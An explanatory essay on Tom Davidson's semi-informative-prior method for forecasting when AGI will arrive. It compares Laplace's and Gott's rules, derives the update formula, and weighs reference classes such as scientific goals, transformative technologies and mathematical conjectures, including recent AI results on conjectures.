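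So Laplace's rule is good enough when the failures far outnumber the trials the forecaster first expected. For AGI at the start of 2020, after 64 failures, the rule is off by a factor of only 1.1 for someone who had expected it to take about ten years, 2.5 for someone who had expected 100 years, and 16 for someone who had expected 1,000. Whether 64 failures are enough therefore depends on how hard the project seemed at the outset, which is the judgement the rule was supposed to avoid.

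The rule does better with questions like whether Christianity will survive the next century. The religion has lasted about 2,000 years, far longer than most people would have expected of a new religion, and that record is the best reason to think it will continue. Laplace's rule gives it about a 5% chance of ending within 100 years.

### When the bias runs the other way

Some of the forecasts that Caves criticises overstate the risk of an event, and others understate it. Gott's rule gives a one-month-old baby a 2.5% chance of dying before the next day's baseball game, which is absurdly high, and a 60-year-old only a 50% chance of dying before 120, which is absurdly low. The rule does not use what people know about how long humans live, so it overstates the risk of death for the young and understates it for the old. Caves therefore chose the oldest dogs for the bet with Gott. At the odds on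 offer, Gott's own rule implied an expected gain of $3,000 for Gott.

Caves gives an extreme example in which a prisoner wakes beside a timer, knowing that it releases poison gas after 30 minutes and seeing that 20 have passed. Gott's rule gives a two-in-three chance of having at least ten more minutes, but the prisoner knows that exactly ten remain. In another of Caves's examples, an atom decays after 20 minutes on average, and its chance of decaying in the next minute is the same however long it has already lasted. Gott's rule gives an atom that has lasted 15 minutes a 20% chance of lasting another hour, but the true chance is 5%.

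A baseball example is closer to forecasting a first success. In 1996 the Chicago White Sox had not won the World Series since 1917. Gott's rule put their chance of winning by 2005 at 10%, while Caves gets 26% by giving each of the 30 clubs an equal chance each year. They won in 2005. For the Chicago Cubs, who had last won in 1908, the rule gave a 50% chance in 2008 that they would go another 99 years without a title. With equal chances, the figure is about 3.5%. The Cubs won in 2016. One win for each club proves little, and Caves doesn't claim that equal chances are the right model. But players, managers and owners all change in much less than 99 years, so a long run of failures is weak evidence about a club's future. Someone who knows this will barely lower the estimate after each lost season.

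The rule's forecast is too low only if the forecaster firmly knows that the event is fairly common or that its chance rises with time. Nobody has the first kind of knowledge about AGI. The second is more plausible, because research builds on earlier work. Davidson tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In these models, the yearly chance of success starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. After about 50 years it is higher than in Davidson's simpler model, but less than twice as high. If the starting probability is 1/300, doubling the estimate for 2020 would still leave it well below Laplace's 1/66.

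Sempere raised another way the record could mislead. If AGI had arrived early and killed everyone, nobody would be here to make a forecast. Forecasters will always find a record without such a disaster, so the record is weaker evidence against a dangerous kind of AGI than it seems. Correcting for this would raise the estimate, but how much to correct is disputed.

The high starting probability can even produce a forecast that is too low, if the forecaster also allows that AGI may be impossible. Suppose someone in 1956 had given impossibility a weight of 20% and Laplace's rule 80%. Sixty-four years without AGI are certain if AGI is impossible, but have only a 1/65 chance under Laplace's rule. By 2020 the weight on impossibility would have risen to 94%, leaving about a 1% chance of AGI by 2036. (Davidson, whose example this is, in reply to Sempere, gives 92% and 1.6%.) If the forecaster had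 instead used a prior that began at 1/100, the failures would have been much less surprising, so the weight on impossibility would have risen only to 29%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would have been 6.3%.

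## A rule that keeps some knowledge of the subject

Laplace's rule goes wrong mainly because it starts every forecast at a probability of 1/2. Davidson keeps the rule's method of adding imagined results to real ones but lets the forecaster choose the starting probability.

The new rule has four inputs. The *first-trial probability* is the chance, judged beforehand, that the first trial succeeds. The number of *virtual successes* determines how slowly the estimate falls as failures accumulate. The start time and the definition of a trial determine how many failures there have been. In this section, each trial is a calendar year and the count starts in 1956.

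### The update rule

A beta distribution with a imagined successes and b imagined failures gives each possible value of p, the unknown chance of success, a weight proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1)

If the chance of success is p, then n trials in a row all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this probability, which changes only the second exponent, from b − 1 to b + n − 1. The real failures therefore add to the imagined ones, and the average becomes a/(a + b + n).

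Davidson rewrites this average in terms of the first two inputs. Call the number of virtual successes v, so that a = v, and call the first-trial probability 1/N. Since the first-trial probability is the share of imagined trials that succeed, there must be vN imagined trials in total. The average is then v/(vN + n), and dividing the top and bottom by v gives:

chance of success on the next trial = 1 / (N + n/v)

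N reflects how hard the project looked at the outset, and n/v is the amount that failures have since added to the denominator. Each failure adds 1 with one virtual success, 2 with half a virtual success, and a tenth with ten. Laplace's rule is the case N = 2 and v = 1, and the Jeffreys prior is the case N = 2 and v = ½.

The formula is older than Davidson's report. Davidson credits the philosopher Rudolf Carnap with the idea of virtual observations, and notes that one of Carnap's rules is mathematically the same as this one with v = 1. Several later writers replaced Laplace's flat prior with a beta distribution, but Davidson found none who treated the start time and the definition of a trial as choices for the forecaster.

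### AGI by 2036

With one virtual success, the chance that the next m trials all fail is a product in which almost everything cancels:

(N + n − 1)/(N + n) × (N + n)/(N + n + 1) × … × (N + n + m − 2)/(N + n + m − 1)

Only the first numerator and the last denominator survive. Subtracting the result from one gives:

chance of a success within the next m trials = m / (N − 1 + n + m)

Before any failures, n is zero, and the chance of success within m years reaches 50% when m = N − 1. A forecaster who starts at 1/300 therefore gives the project a 50% chance of succeeding within 299 years.

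Davidson's central first-trial probability for AGI is 1/300, based on the records of past research projects. With 64 failures by the start of 2020 and 16 more trials before 2036, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/(299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379, or 4.2%, compared with 20% under Laplace's rule. The date by which AGI is as likely as not is the end of 2382, rather than the end of 2084 under Laplace's rule.

Starting at 1/300 has the same effect as using Laplace's rule with 298 extra failures. So Laplace's rule would also give 4.2% to someone who started counting failed years in 1658.

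The forecast depends heavily on N. The table shows the chance of success in the first 16 years of research, as seen from 1956, and in the 16 years from 2020, after 64 failures.

| First-trial probability | First 16 years, seen from 1956 | 16 years from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 1/3,000 | 0.53% | 0.52% |

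The failures lower the forecast most for people who expected quick success. They halve the forecast of someone who started at 1/50 but barely change that of someone who started at 1/1,000, who did not expect AGI by 2020. With one virtual success, they also keep the forecast for 2036 from exceeding 20%, however high the first-trial probability.

Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter companion to the main report, uses this to answer people who think AGI must be far off because researchers have tried for so long without success. That record is a good reason to doubt a forecast above about 15% for AGI by 2036, but it can't justify one below 5%. Anyone who gives 1% must have thought from the start that AGI would be extremely hard, or be relying on evidence about AI itself.

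### Virtual successes

Suppose a project starts with a 1/100 chance of success in its first year and then fails for 100 years. The table below shows the estimate for the next year with different numbers of virtual successes, and the chance of AGI by 2036 from three starting points.

| Virtual successes | 1/100 after 100 failures | AGI by 2036, starting at 1/100 | Starting at 1/300 | Starting at 1/1,000 |
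|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/1,100 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 1/300 | 6.4% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 1/200 | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 1/150 | 11% | 4.7% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 1/110 | 14% | 5.1% | 1.6% |

With ten virtual successes, a century of failure lowers the estimated yearly chance of success only from 1/100 to 1/110. Davidson thinks it should fall further, because a century of failure would be mildly surprising if the yearly chance were 1/100, happening about 37% of the time. With 0.1 virtual successes, just 50 years of failure lower the estimate from 1/100 to 1/600, although a project with a yearly chance of 1/100 would fail for that long about 60% of the time.

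The reason is the shape of the prior. With 0.1 virtual successes, the forecaster thinks there is a more than 50% chance that p is below 1/10,000, even though its average is 1/100. A small chance of much higher values keeps the average at 1/100, and a few decades of failure are enough to make those values much less likely. This prior would suit someone who knew that AGI was either fairly easy or almost impossible. With one virtual success, the chance that p is below 1/10,000 is only 1%. With ten, the forecaster is about 95% sure that p is between 0.5% and 1.7%, which would suit someone who had seen many very similar projects.

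Davidson connects the number of virtual successes to reference classes. If AGI clearly belonged to one group of projects that were all about equally hard, the forecaster could be confident about its difficulty and use more virtual successes. Davidson thinks AGI instead loosely resembles several groups, and that the projects within each group vary a lot, so fewer virtual successes make sense.

Davidson chooses values of v from 0.5 to 1, mainly because they give the most reasonable-looking updates. A weaker argument is that very low values of p seem more plausible than slightly higher ones, so the prior density should not fall towards zero as p approaches zero, which happens when v is above 1. Davidson usually picks 1, partly because it makes the median easy to work out.

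None of these reasons is strong, but the choice makes little difference if the first-trial probability is low. At 1/300, moving from 1 virtual success to 0.5 lowers the forecast for 2036 by 0.6 percentage points. The choice matters more over longer periods. At 1/100, the same change cuts the chance of AGI by 2100 from 33% to 23%. Davidson's claim that the failures can't justify a forecast below 5% also depends on this choice, since 1/100 with 0.1 virtual successes gives 2%.

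Davidson rejects the total number of imagined trials as a measure of resistance because its meaning changes with the first-trial probability. If the total is always 20, then 20 failures halve any starting probability. A fall from 1/2 to 1/4 is cautious, but a fall from 1/500 to 1/1,000 is too large, because a project that hard would fail 20 times in a row 96% of the time. If the number of virtual successes is fixed at ten instead, the same failures lower 1/2 to 1/4 but 1/500 only to 1/502.

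### Why the unit of time stops mattering

Early forecasts from Laplace's rule depend on the length chosen for a trial. The new rule avoids this if the forecaster first decides how likely success is over a stated period, then works out the first-trial probability from that.

Suppose the forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in the first 20 years of research. With yearly trials and one virtual success, 20/(N − 1 + 20) must equal 1/10, so N is 181. With monthly trials, the same period has 240 trials, so N is 2,161. The chance of AGI in the 16 years from 2020 is then 16/260 with yearly trials and 192/3,120 with monthly trials, which is 6.2% in both cases.

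The match is exact because the median wait, in years, is the same in both cases. Call it M (here 180 years). If T years have passed without success, then:

chance of success within the next t years = t / (M + T + t)

The equivalent formula for Laplace's rule has u, the length of one trial, in place of M. A forecaster who uses Laplace's rule with yearly trials therefore assumes a median wait of one year, and one who uses monthly trials assumes a median wait of one month. Under the new rule, the forecaster must choose the median wait deliberately.

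The method works only if the forecaster recalculates N when the length of a trial changes. Keeping a first-trial probability of 1/300 while switching from yearly to monthly trials would shorten the assumed median wait from 299 years to 25 and raise the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 15%.

When v is not 1, changing the unit still has a small effect. According to a footnote in the Open Philanthropy edition of Davidson's report, this effect is smaller than the rounding error in a two-figure percentage if there are more than five trials before the forecast date and more than five after it.

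Starting from a stated period also reduces the effect of the number of virtual successes. A forecaster who assumes a 50% chance of AGI within the first 100 years needs a first-trial probability of 1/101 with one virtual success and about 1/68 with half of one. The forecasts for 2036 are then 8.9% and 7.3%, compared with 8.9% and 6.4% if the first-trial probability is 1/100 in both cases.

### The whole curve

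The rule also gives an unconditional probability for every year, as seen from 1956. With one virtual success, the chance that the project fails for the first n years is (N − 1)/(N − 1 + n). The chance that the first success comes in year n is the drop from one year's figure to the next:

(N − 1) / ((N − 2 + n) × (N − 1 + n))

Statisticians call this a *beta-geometric distribution*. With a first-year chance of 1/300 (0.33%), the chance that the project first succeeds in a given year falls to 0.23% for the 65th year and 0.08% for the 300th. It falls because the project may already have succeeded, and because each year of failure is evidence that the project is hard.

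The table shows the chance that a project with a first-trial probability of 1/300 is still unfinished after various periods. The last column is for an unlimited number of virtual successes.

| Years of effort | v = 0.5 | v = 1 | v unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 71% | 67% | 61% |
| 300 | 58% | 50% | 37% |
| 1,200 | 33% | 20% | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 12% | 3% | almost 0 |

After a very long run of failures, n/v is much larger than N, so the estimate for the next trial is close to v/n and barely depends on the first-trial probability. The forecast approaches a Pareto curve whose exponent α is the number of virtual successes. With one virtual success, the rule eventually behaves like the Lindy effect on its median reading, in which the median remaining wait equals the time already spent. With half a virtual success, the median remaining wait is three times as long as the time already spent.

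Davidson objects to using a Pareto curve from the start because it gives a project that has failed for one year the same chance of succeeding in the next year as a project that has failed for 30 years has of succeeding in the next 30. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, his rule gives chances of 0.3% and 8.4% instead. After 3,000 years of failure, the chance of success in the next 3,000 is 48%, close to the 50% that the Pareto curve gives at every age.

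At the other extreme, as v grows without limit, failures stop affecting the estimate and the curve becomes a *geometric distribution*, which describes the number of rolls it takes to get a six on a die. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 5.2%. Davidson rejects this as well, because a forecaster who had seen 10,000 years of failed effort would still put the next year's chance at 1/300, compared with 1/10,300 with one virtual success.

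The rule handles deadlines badly. With one virtual success, someone who is 90% sure that a project will succeed within 100 years has to give it a 50% chance of succeeding in the first 11. This is because the distribution has a long tail, so it can leave just 10% for everything after year 100 only by putting most of the probability near the start. For the same reason, the rule can't represent the belief that AGI will probably arrive between 2050 and 2070. Davidson recommends other distributions for forecasters who know of a deadline, such as one that is flat between a start and an end date.

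### Research is not a series of identical trials

The rule assumes that every year has the same chance of success and that one year's work does not raise the chance in the next. Some readers of Epoch AI's guide rejected the model for this reason, and one called any conclusions drawn from it worthless. They argued that attempts at an invention have little or no chance until the prerequisites are in place, after which success becomes almost inevitable. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb even if thousands of them had worked on it for centuries. Humphry Davy produced a short-lived electric light in the early 19th century, and inventors were patenting bulbs about 40 years before Thomas Edison made one cheap and durable enough to sell widely.

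A defender of the model replied that Edison's search resembled repeated trials, since he tested thousands of plant materials as filaments and any of them might have worked. But those tests were only the last stage of a much longer effort, and Davidson's 64 failures are meant to cover the whole effort to build AGI.

The critics are right that the model describes poorly how inventions happen. Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic and defends the forecast in other ways. One is to count failures only from when success became possible. If AGI was out of reach until 1966, there were 54 failures by 2020 instead of 64, and the forecast rises only from 4.2% to 4.3%. Davidson admits that this is crude, because the chance of success would have risen gradually instead of jumping from zero in 1966. Davidson's models with several steps avoid the jump, and their estimates for 2020 are within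 a factor of two of the simpler rule's.

Davidson's main defence is that a forecaster could treat the beta-geometric curve simply as a statement of how likely AGI is to take each number of years, without believing anything about repeated attempts. The forecast for 2036 then depends on how much of the curve lies between 2020 and 2036. Davidson argues that this is determined mostly by how hard AGI seemed at the outset, how much the failures count and how fast research effort grows, and that other sensible curves with the same inputs would change the answer by less than a factor of two.

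To test this, Davidson compares three curves with the same first-year probability: the preferred curve, with one virtual success; the geometric curve; and one that gives every year the same unconditional probability. When the first-year probability is 1/300, they give AGI by 2036 a chance of 4.2%, 5.2% and 5.3%, respectively. When it is 1/100, the chances are 8.9%, 15% and 16%, which are still within a factor of two, though only just.

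This does not fully answer the critics, who think the first year's chance was practically zero and so would not use it to match the curves. A fairer test is to match the curves on the chance of success within the first 100 years, which is 25% in Davidson's central case. A forecaster who believed that AGI could not arrive before 2016, and who spread the 25% evenly over the 40 years from 2016 through 2055, would put the chance of AGI by 2036, given none by 2020, at about 10%, or 2.4 times Davidson's figure. If the forecaster instead thought AGI impossible before 2036, the chance would be zero.

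Davidson replies that nobody in 1956 had good reason to single out those particular years. Even if a threshold looks sharp in hindsight, someone who can't see it coming has to average over the many decades in which it could fall, and the average is a fairly smooth curve. This is a reasonable defence for the isolated person in Davidson's thought experiment, who hears nothing about what AI systems can do, but it does not help a forecaster who can tell which prerequisites are still missing. Davidson also calls the argument "not water-tight" and lists about a dozen other distributions that might be worth trying. One of them, the Lomax distribution, would change nothing, because the beta-geometric curve turns into it as the trials become very short.

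## Estimating the starting probability from past projects

The first-trial probability affects Davidson's forecast more than any other input, and the update rule doesn't determine it. Davidson estimates it from other projects by listing several reference classes that AGI might belong to, using each one to estimate the probability or at least put a limit on it, and then weighting the results by how relevant each class seems.

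Davidson illustrates the method with invented numbers. If researchers solve a quarter of hard computer science problems within 20 years, the first-trial probability is 1/61, assuming one virtual success. If technologies with as much effect on automation as AGI appear less than once a century, the yearly chance is below 1/100. If scientific fields reach ambitious goals within 50 years more than 5% of the time, the first-trial probability is above about 1/950. The first estimate exceeds the limit set by the second. Someone who thinks AGI is more like a large collection of hard problems than a single one could discount the first estimate and settle on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

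Davidson uses four reference classes. He chose them because they yielded usable numbers, not because they were the closest matches to AGI, and he calls all of the arguments fairly weak.

### Ambitious goals of scientific fields

Davidson gives the most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious field of science or engineering is trying to build. "Feasible" means that a large share of experts think the technology will be possible eventually, and a reasonable share think it may be possible within decades.

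The ideal evidence would be the success rate of such fields. Davidson didn't have that rate, so the supplement *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* lists successes instead. It lists 11, counting the work on DNA twice because it gives two end dates for that work.

| Advance | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam power | 1712, first commercial engine | 1860, 80% of US power | 148 |
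| Chemical elements | 1789, Lavoisier's textbook | 1871, Mendeleev's periodic table | 82 |
| Electrification of the US and Britain | 1880 | 1960 | 80 |
| Solar power | 1881, first solar panel | 2017, 2.6% of the world's electricity | 136 |
| Particle physics | 1895, electron still unknown | 1970, Standard Model | 75 |
| Antibiotics | 1900 | 1962, most of today's classes in use | 62 |
| Flight | 1900 | 1969, Moon landing and jumbo jet | 69 |
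| Role of DNA | 1927 | 1957, link from DNA to proteins understood | 30 |
| Reading and editing DNA | 1927 | 2020 | 93 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1930 | 1945 | 15 |
| Computing | 1945, first general-purpose digital computer | 2015, 3 billion people online | 70 |

The median is 75 years and the mean is 78. If AGI takes about as long, the first-trial probability should be between 1/100 and 1/50, and Davidson uses 1/50 as an optimistic estimate.

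The conservative estimate is 1/300, which gives a 25% chance of success in the first 100 years. Davidson has several reasons for going lower. AGI may be harder than anything in the table. It may also turn out to be thousands of specialised systems, and a field could easily need more than a century to cover every human task. Goals announced in advance may fail more often than open-ended exploration. The table also leaves out failed projects, so Davidson cuts the estimate by a factor of three.

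At the other end, Davidson thinks it would be overconfident to give AGI less than a 3% chance in its first century, or less than 1% in its first 30 years. The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, and most experts think machines can have it. Those limits put the first-trial probability above 1/3000. Davidson would give AGI about a 5% chance in its first 50 years, which raises the floor to about 1/1000.

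### What a list of successes leaves out

Laplace's rule gives a project a 1/76, or 1.3%, chance of lasting longer than 75 years. Five of the 11 advances took longer than that, so the rule is plainly wrong for projects of this kind. A rule that starts at 1/300 gives an 80% chance, which looks too high, since 75 years is the list's median and only about half the projects outlasted it. Using that median directly would give a first-trial probability of 1/76, and a 10% chance of AGI by 2036 instead of 4.2%.

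But the list can't support that reading, because it contains only projects that finished. Leaving out the failures makes the whole group look easier than it was. Even among projects that eventually succeed, the quick ones get onto the list first. For example, a project that began in 1900 and takes 300 years won't appear on it until 2200.

To see how much this matters, suppose that many projects all began 200 years ago and that a historian today records only the ones that succeeded. The table, calculated with one virtual success, shows what the historian would find.

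| First-trial probability | Chance of lasting more than 75 years | Finished within 200 years | Median time among the finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.3% | 99.5% | 1 year |
| 1/100 | 57% | 67% | 50 years |
| 1/300 | 80% | 40% | 75 years |
| 1/1000 | 93% | 17% | 91 years |
| 1/3000 | 98% | 6% | 97 years |

At 1/300, the finished projects have a median of 75 years, the same as Davidson's list, although most of the projects are still unfinished. The exact match is luck, since nine of Davidson's 11 cases began less than 200 years ago. Between 1/300 and 1/3000, the median among the finished projects rises only from 75 to 97 years, while the share that finished (last column) falls from 40% to 6%. A list of successes is therefore good evidence against Laplace's rule, but to choose between 1/300 and 1/3000 the forecaster also needs to know how many projects failed.

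The dates are also a problem. The clock for the Standard Model starts in 1895, before physicists had conceived of it. In four of the 11 cases (steam, electricity, solar power and computing), the clock starts at or after the invention and measures how long the technology took to spread. The clock for flight runs from 1900 to the Moon landing, although the Wright brothers flew in 1903. Stopping the clock at the first working version would make the median duration much shorter.

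It isn't obvious which end date suits AGI. AI Impacts' *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* finds that the first version of a technology almost always has very little practical value, and that improvement is fast after that. Davidson's definition requires AGI to cost no more than a human worker, so a slow and expensive first version wouldn't count, but AGI could meet the definition before most businesses were using it. The right date falls somewhere between the first version and widespread use, which is another reason not to put much faith in the 75-year figure.

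### Limits from transformative technologies

Two of Davidson's classes set only upper limits. The first is a check on the method. Scientists and engineers are trying to build many exciting technologies, and if each gets the same starting probability as AGI, the forecasts could add up to an implausible number of breakthroughs.

Davidson assumes that researchers in 2020 were pursuing ten transformative technologies and expects fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in the next decade. This gives an upper limit of 1/100 on the first-trial probability, and a stricter expectation of 0.25 gives 1/300. Both limits roughly follow from the update rule if people had pursued all ten technologies for as long as AGI. Under that assumption, a first-trial probability of 1/100 gives each technology a 5.8% chance of arriving in the decade, so the expected number of arrivals is 0.58. At 1/300 the expected number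 is 0.27, and under Laplace's rule it would be 1.3.

Davidson puts very little weight on this limit. The number of technologies is a guess, and counting 20 instead of 10 would double the expected number of arrivals. The limit also applies to the average of the group, so AGI's own probability could be higher if it is easier than most of the others.

The other limit comes from how often technology has transformed work and society, as AGI probably would. Davidson counts only two developments that clearly did so, the Neolithic Revolution (the start of farming) and the Industrial Revolution. Two in 10,000 years would suggest a yearly chance of 1/5,000. But Davidson assumes such developments are more likely when technology is improving faster, so a year with 2% progress is twice as likely to bring one as a year with 1%. Most technological progress is recent, so this assumption raises the estimate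 for the late 1950s to between 1/130 and 1/40.

The chance of AGI in a given year can't be higher than the chance of any transformative technology, so Davidson sets a limit of 1/130, though the report's shorter companion uses 1/100. This is a useful reply to people who dismiss AGI because its effects would be too large to be believable, since such effects are rare but not so rare that the probability must be negligible.

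The result depends mostly on the assumption about progress, which raises the naive figure by a factor of about 40 to 125 and can be tested on only two cases. The limit is also proportional to the count, so someone who thinks only the Industrial Revolution was comparable to AGI would halve it. Someone who thinks nothing in history was comparable would get a limit of zero, which is the same problem that arises with unprecedented events.

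The two limits are also stricter together than either is alone. If transformative developments arrive at a rate of 1/130 to 1/40 a year, and AGI is one of ten equally likely candidates for the next one, its probability is 1/1,300 to 1/400 a year, which is lower than Davidson's central estimate. But few of the ten technologies would change the world as much as farming did, so AGI's share of the total probability would be more than a tenth.

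### Mathematical conjectures

The fourth class, mathematical conjectures, has the best data. A conjecture is a statement that someone believes to be true but nobody has proved. Conjectures have clear starting dates, and mathematicians agree on when somebody has settled one. Developing AGI might resemble settling a conjecture if it depends on a single deep insight.

Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports a study by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The group collected the conjectures it found on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when people posed and resolved them, and updated the list in 2020. Unlike Davidson's 11 advances, this list includes cases that are still unresolved. The group analysed it with the *Kaplan-Meier estimator*, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study.

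For each age at which a conjecture was solved, the method takes the conjectures that had stayed open at least that long and calculates the share that stayed open longer. It then multiplies these shares. Suppose mathematicians solved one conjecture after 20 years and another after 80, and two others are still open after 50 and 100 years. At age 20, three of the four stay open. At age 80, only two of those three count, because the third is just 50 years old, and one of the two stays open. The estimated chance of staying open for more than 80 years is 3/4 × 1/2, or 37.5%. A forecaster who looked only at the two solved conjectures would conclude that all conjectures are solved within 80 years.

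AI Impacts found that the share of conjectures still open falls exponentially, halving every 117 years. An open conjecture therefore has about a 1/170 chance of being resolved each year, which Davidson uses as the first-trial probability.

An exponential curve means that the hazard rate is constant, so a conjecture that has been open for a century is as likely to be resolved next year as a new one. This is surprising, because easy conjectures should be resolved first, leaving the hard ones. Perhaps the conjectures that get onto Wikipedia are about equally hard, or perhaps the growing number of mathematicians offsets the increasing difficulty. A constant hazard rate doesn't fit Davidson's rule, in which failures lower the estimate. Starting at 1/170 with one virtual success, the rule gives a median wait of 169 years instead of 117 and a 6.4% chance of AGI by 2036. Raising the starting probability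 to match the 117-year median gives 8.1%, and a constant yearly chance of 1/170 gives 9.0%.

Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, got a similar rate from an earlier version of Wikipedia's list. They had 144 conjectures, 60 of them settled. The simplest model that fitted gave each open conjecture a constant 1% chance of being settled each year, but other curves fitted almost as well, and they doubted that the data could support any firm conclusion. The number of new conjectures per year was growing by about 2% annually, roughly in line with world population, so most conjectures were young and few had been around long enough to take a century or more. The list was also probably missing many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades, since people tend to remember the ones that resisted for a long time.

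Their paper responded to a 2010 forecast in *New Scientist* by Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland, who had used 18 solved problems to estimate a 50% chance that P versus NP, a famous and still open question about which problems computers can solve quickly, would be settled by 2024. Readers objected that the sample contained only solved problems. Hisano and Sornette estimated 41%, and called the earlier forecast rather optimistic but of the right order of magnitude. However, a yearly chance of 1% also gives 41% over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem. Given that the problem was still open in 2012, the same rate gives only 11% for the remaining 12 years.

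Lists of solved conjectures remain common. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) includes a table of conjectures that mathematicians have proved since 1960. The Adams conjecture took eight years to prove and the Heawood conjecture took 78. Such a table can be used to measure how much mathematicians achieve, but not to estimate how long a new conjecture is likely to remain open.

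### What 2026 did to the rate

Both studies measured how quickly human mathematicians settle conjectures. In 2026 AI systems began to settle them too. The Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when certain systems of polynomial equations can be reversed, had been open since 1939. Fortune (2026) reported that an AI model found a counterexample in July and that mathematicians had checked it by the next morning.

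AI has solved a larger number of smaller problems. Many come from Paul Erdős, a 20th-century mathematician who left 1,179 conjectures, according to a website described in Scientific American. Nature reports that a GPT model solved one from 1966 using an approach that earlier attempts had not tried. On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more advances by an unreleased model called Astra, including solutions to three Erdős problems, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). In an earlier interview, the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that the open problems AI had solved by then were about as hard as easier questions in a school competition.

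The Manifold prediction-market question *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* provides a rough comparison. The 129 are the open conjectures on Wikipedia's list in August 2025. At a yearly chance of 1/170 each, about 0.8 of them would be settled per year. AI settled at least one in 2026, the Jacobian conjecture, but this doesn't show that the rate has risen, because a rate of 0.8 a year would produce at least one in just over half of all years. The way AI now solves problems is better evidence of a rise. Collas (2026) writes in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that language models now solve long-open problems for a few thousand dollars' worth of computation. According to The Decoder, the mathematician Timothy Gowers says that a GPT model twice solved, at the first attempt, a problem that had taken up a lot of his own time.

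The new rate, like the old one, is hard to measure because the number of attempts is unknown. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao described AI's results as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". AI has since solved much more important problems, but calculating a success rate still requires counting the failures. Some of the early successes were forgotten proofs that AI models found in obscure papers, so some conjectures on the lists had already been proved. Counting these as unsolved makes the historical rate look lower than it was.

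A hazard rate measured under one kind of effort may not hold under another. A conjecture's age is a poor measure of the work put into it. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician, told The Washington Post that it is a misconception that mathematicians pull conjectures from a box and try to prove them. They choose problems that interest them, and a conjecture can go for decades with hardly anyone working on it. An AI system, however, can try every problem on a list within days. A forecaster who had used the 1/170 rate at the start of 2020 would have given the Jacobian conjecture a 4% chance of being resolved by the end of 2026. That forecast would have been reasonable if mathematicians had gone on working as before.

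Repeating the study with the 2026 results and raising the first-trial probability for AGI would be a mistake, for two reasons. AI Impacts' method groups conjectures by age, so a sudden change in one calendar year, which affects old and new conjectures alike, would be spread over the whole curve and hard to see. More importantly, the new rate partly reflects how good AI has become, which is evidence that Davidson's prior excludes. A forecaster who used the new rate and then updated on AI's mathematical ability would count the same results twice. The old rate is still the right one for the isolated person in Davidson's thought experiment.

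### From four classes to one number

The table puts the four classes together, with the forecast that each gives for AGI by 2036.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 | Davidson's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of scientific fields | 1/3000 at least; 1/300 conservative; 1/50 optimistic | 0.5%; 4.2%; 12% | Most |
| Past transformative technologies | below 1/130 | below 7.7% | Some |
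| Technologies that researchers are pursuing now | below 1/100, or below 1/300 | below 8.9%, or below 4.2% | Little |
| Mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 6.4% | Least |

Davidson settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 without using a formula to combine these, and he prefers the higher end. If he had to choose one number, it would be about 1/300, "perhaps higher". The range implies a 1.5% to 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036. Values much higher than 1/100 would make the 64 failures strong evidence that AGI is impossible.

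The central figure depends mostly on the cut for selection bias. Without it, the conservative estimate from the first class would be about 1/100, and the forecast for 2036 would be 8.9% instead of 4.2%. Davidson has no data on failed projects to support a factor of three. Some cut is clearly justified, but a factor of ten would be as easy to defend, and it would reduce the forecast to 1.5%. Davidson admits that a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction.

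His sense of the right answer also influenced the inputs. One reason he gives for choosing 1/300 is that the resulting 25% chance of success in the first century "feels roughly right". This is a sensible check on a number based on weak evidence, but it means the forecast isn't independent of the intuitions a reader might test it against.

### Choosing the class

The results also depend on which classes the forecaster thinks of. An event belongs to many classes, each with its own frequency, and the frequencies don't determine which class to use. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. AGI can be classed as a goal of a scientific field, a piece of software, a possible second industrial revolution or a very old dream, and each class has a different historical record.

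Hans Reichenbach's traditional answer is to use the narrowest reference class that has reliable statistics. But the narrowest class that contains AGI has only one member and no successes, and every broader class requires a judgement about which differences matter. Alan Hájek, a philosopher who also reviewed Davidson's report, argued in 2007 that choosing a class is a problem even for people who treat probability as a degree of belief rather than a frequency, because they need some reason to hold one degree of belief over another.

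Davidson's reviewers suggested several other reference classes, and some would have changed the forecast a lot. One was extremely hard ancient ambitions, such as immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the Moon. Of these six, only flying to the Moon has been achieved. If people have wanted each of them for about 2,500 years, that is one success in a combined 15,000 years. A first-trial probability of 1/15,000 gives AGI a 0.1% chance by 2036.

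Another suggestion was to use the time between the first idea for a technology and its first working version. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose computer in the 1830s, and engineers built the first electronic one in 1945. If about a century is typical, the first-trial probability is about 1/100, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 9%, or 90 times the estimate from the ancient ambitions. But the computer is another example chosen because it was eventually built.

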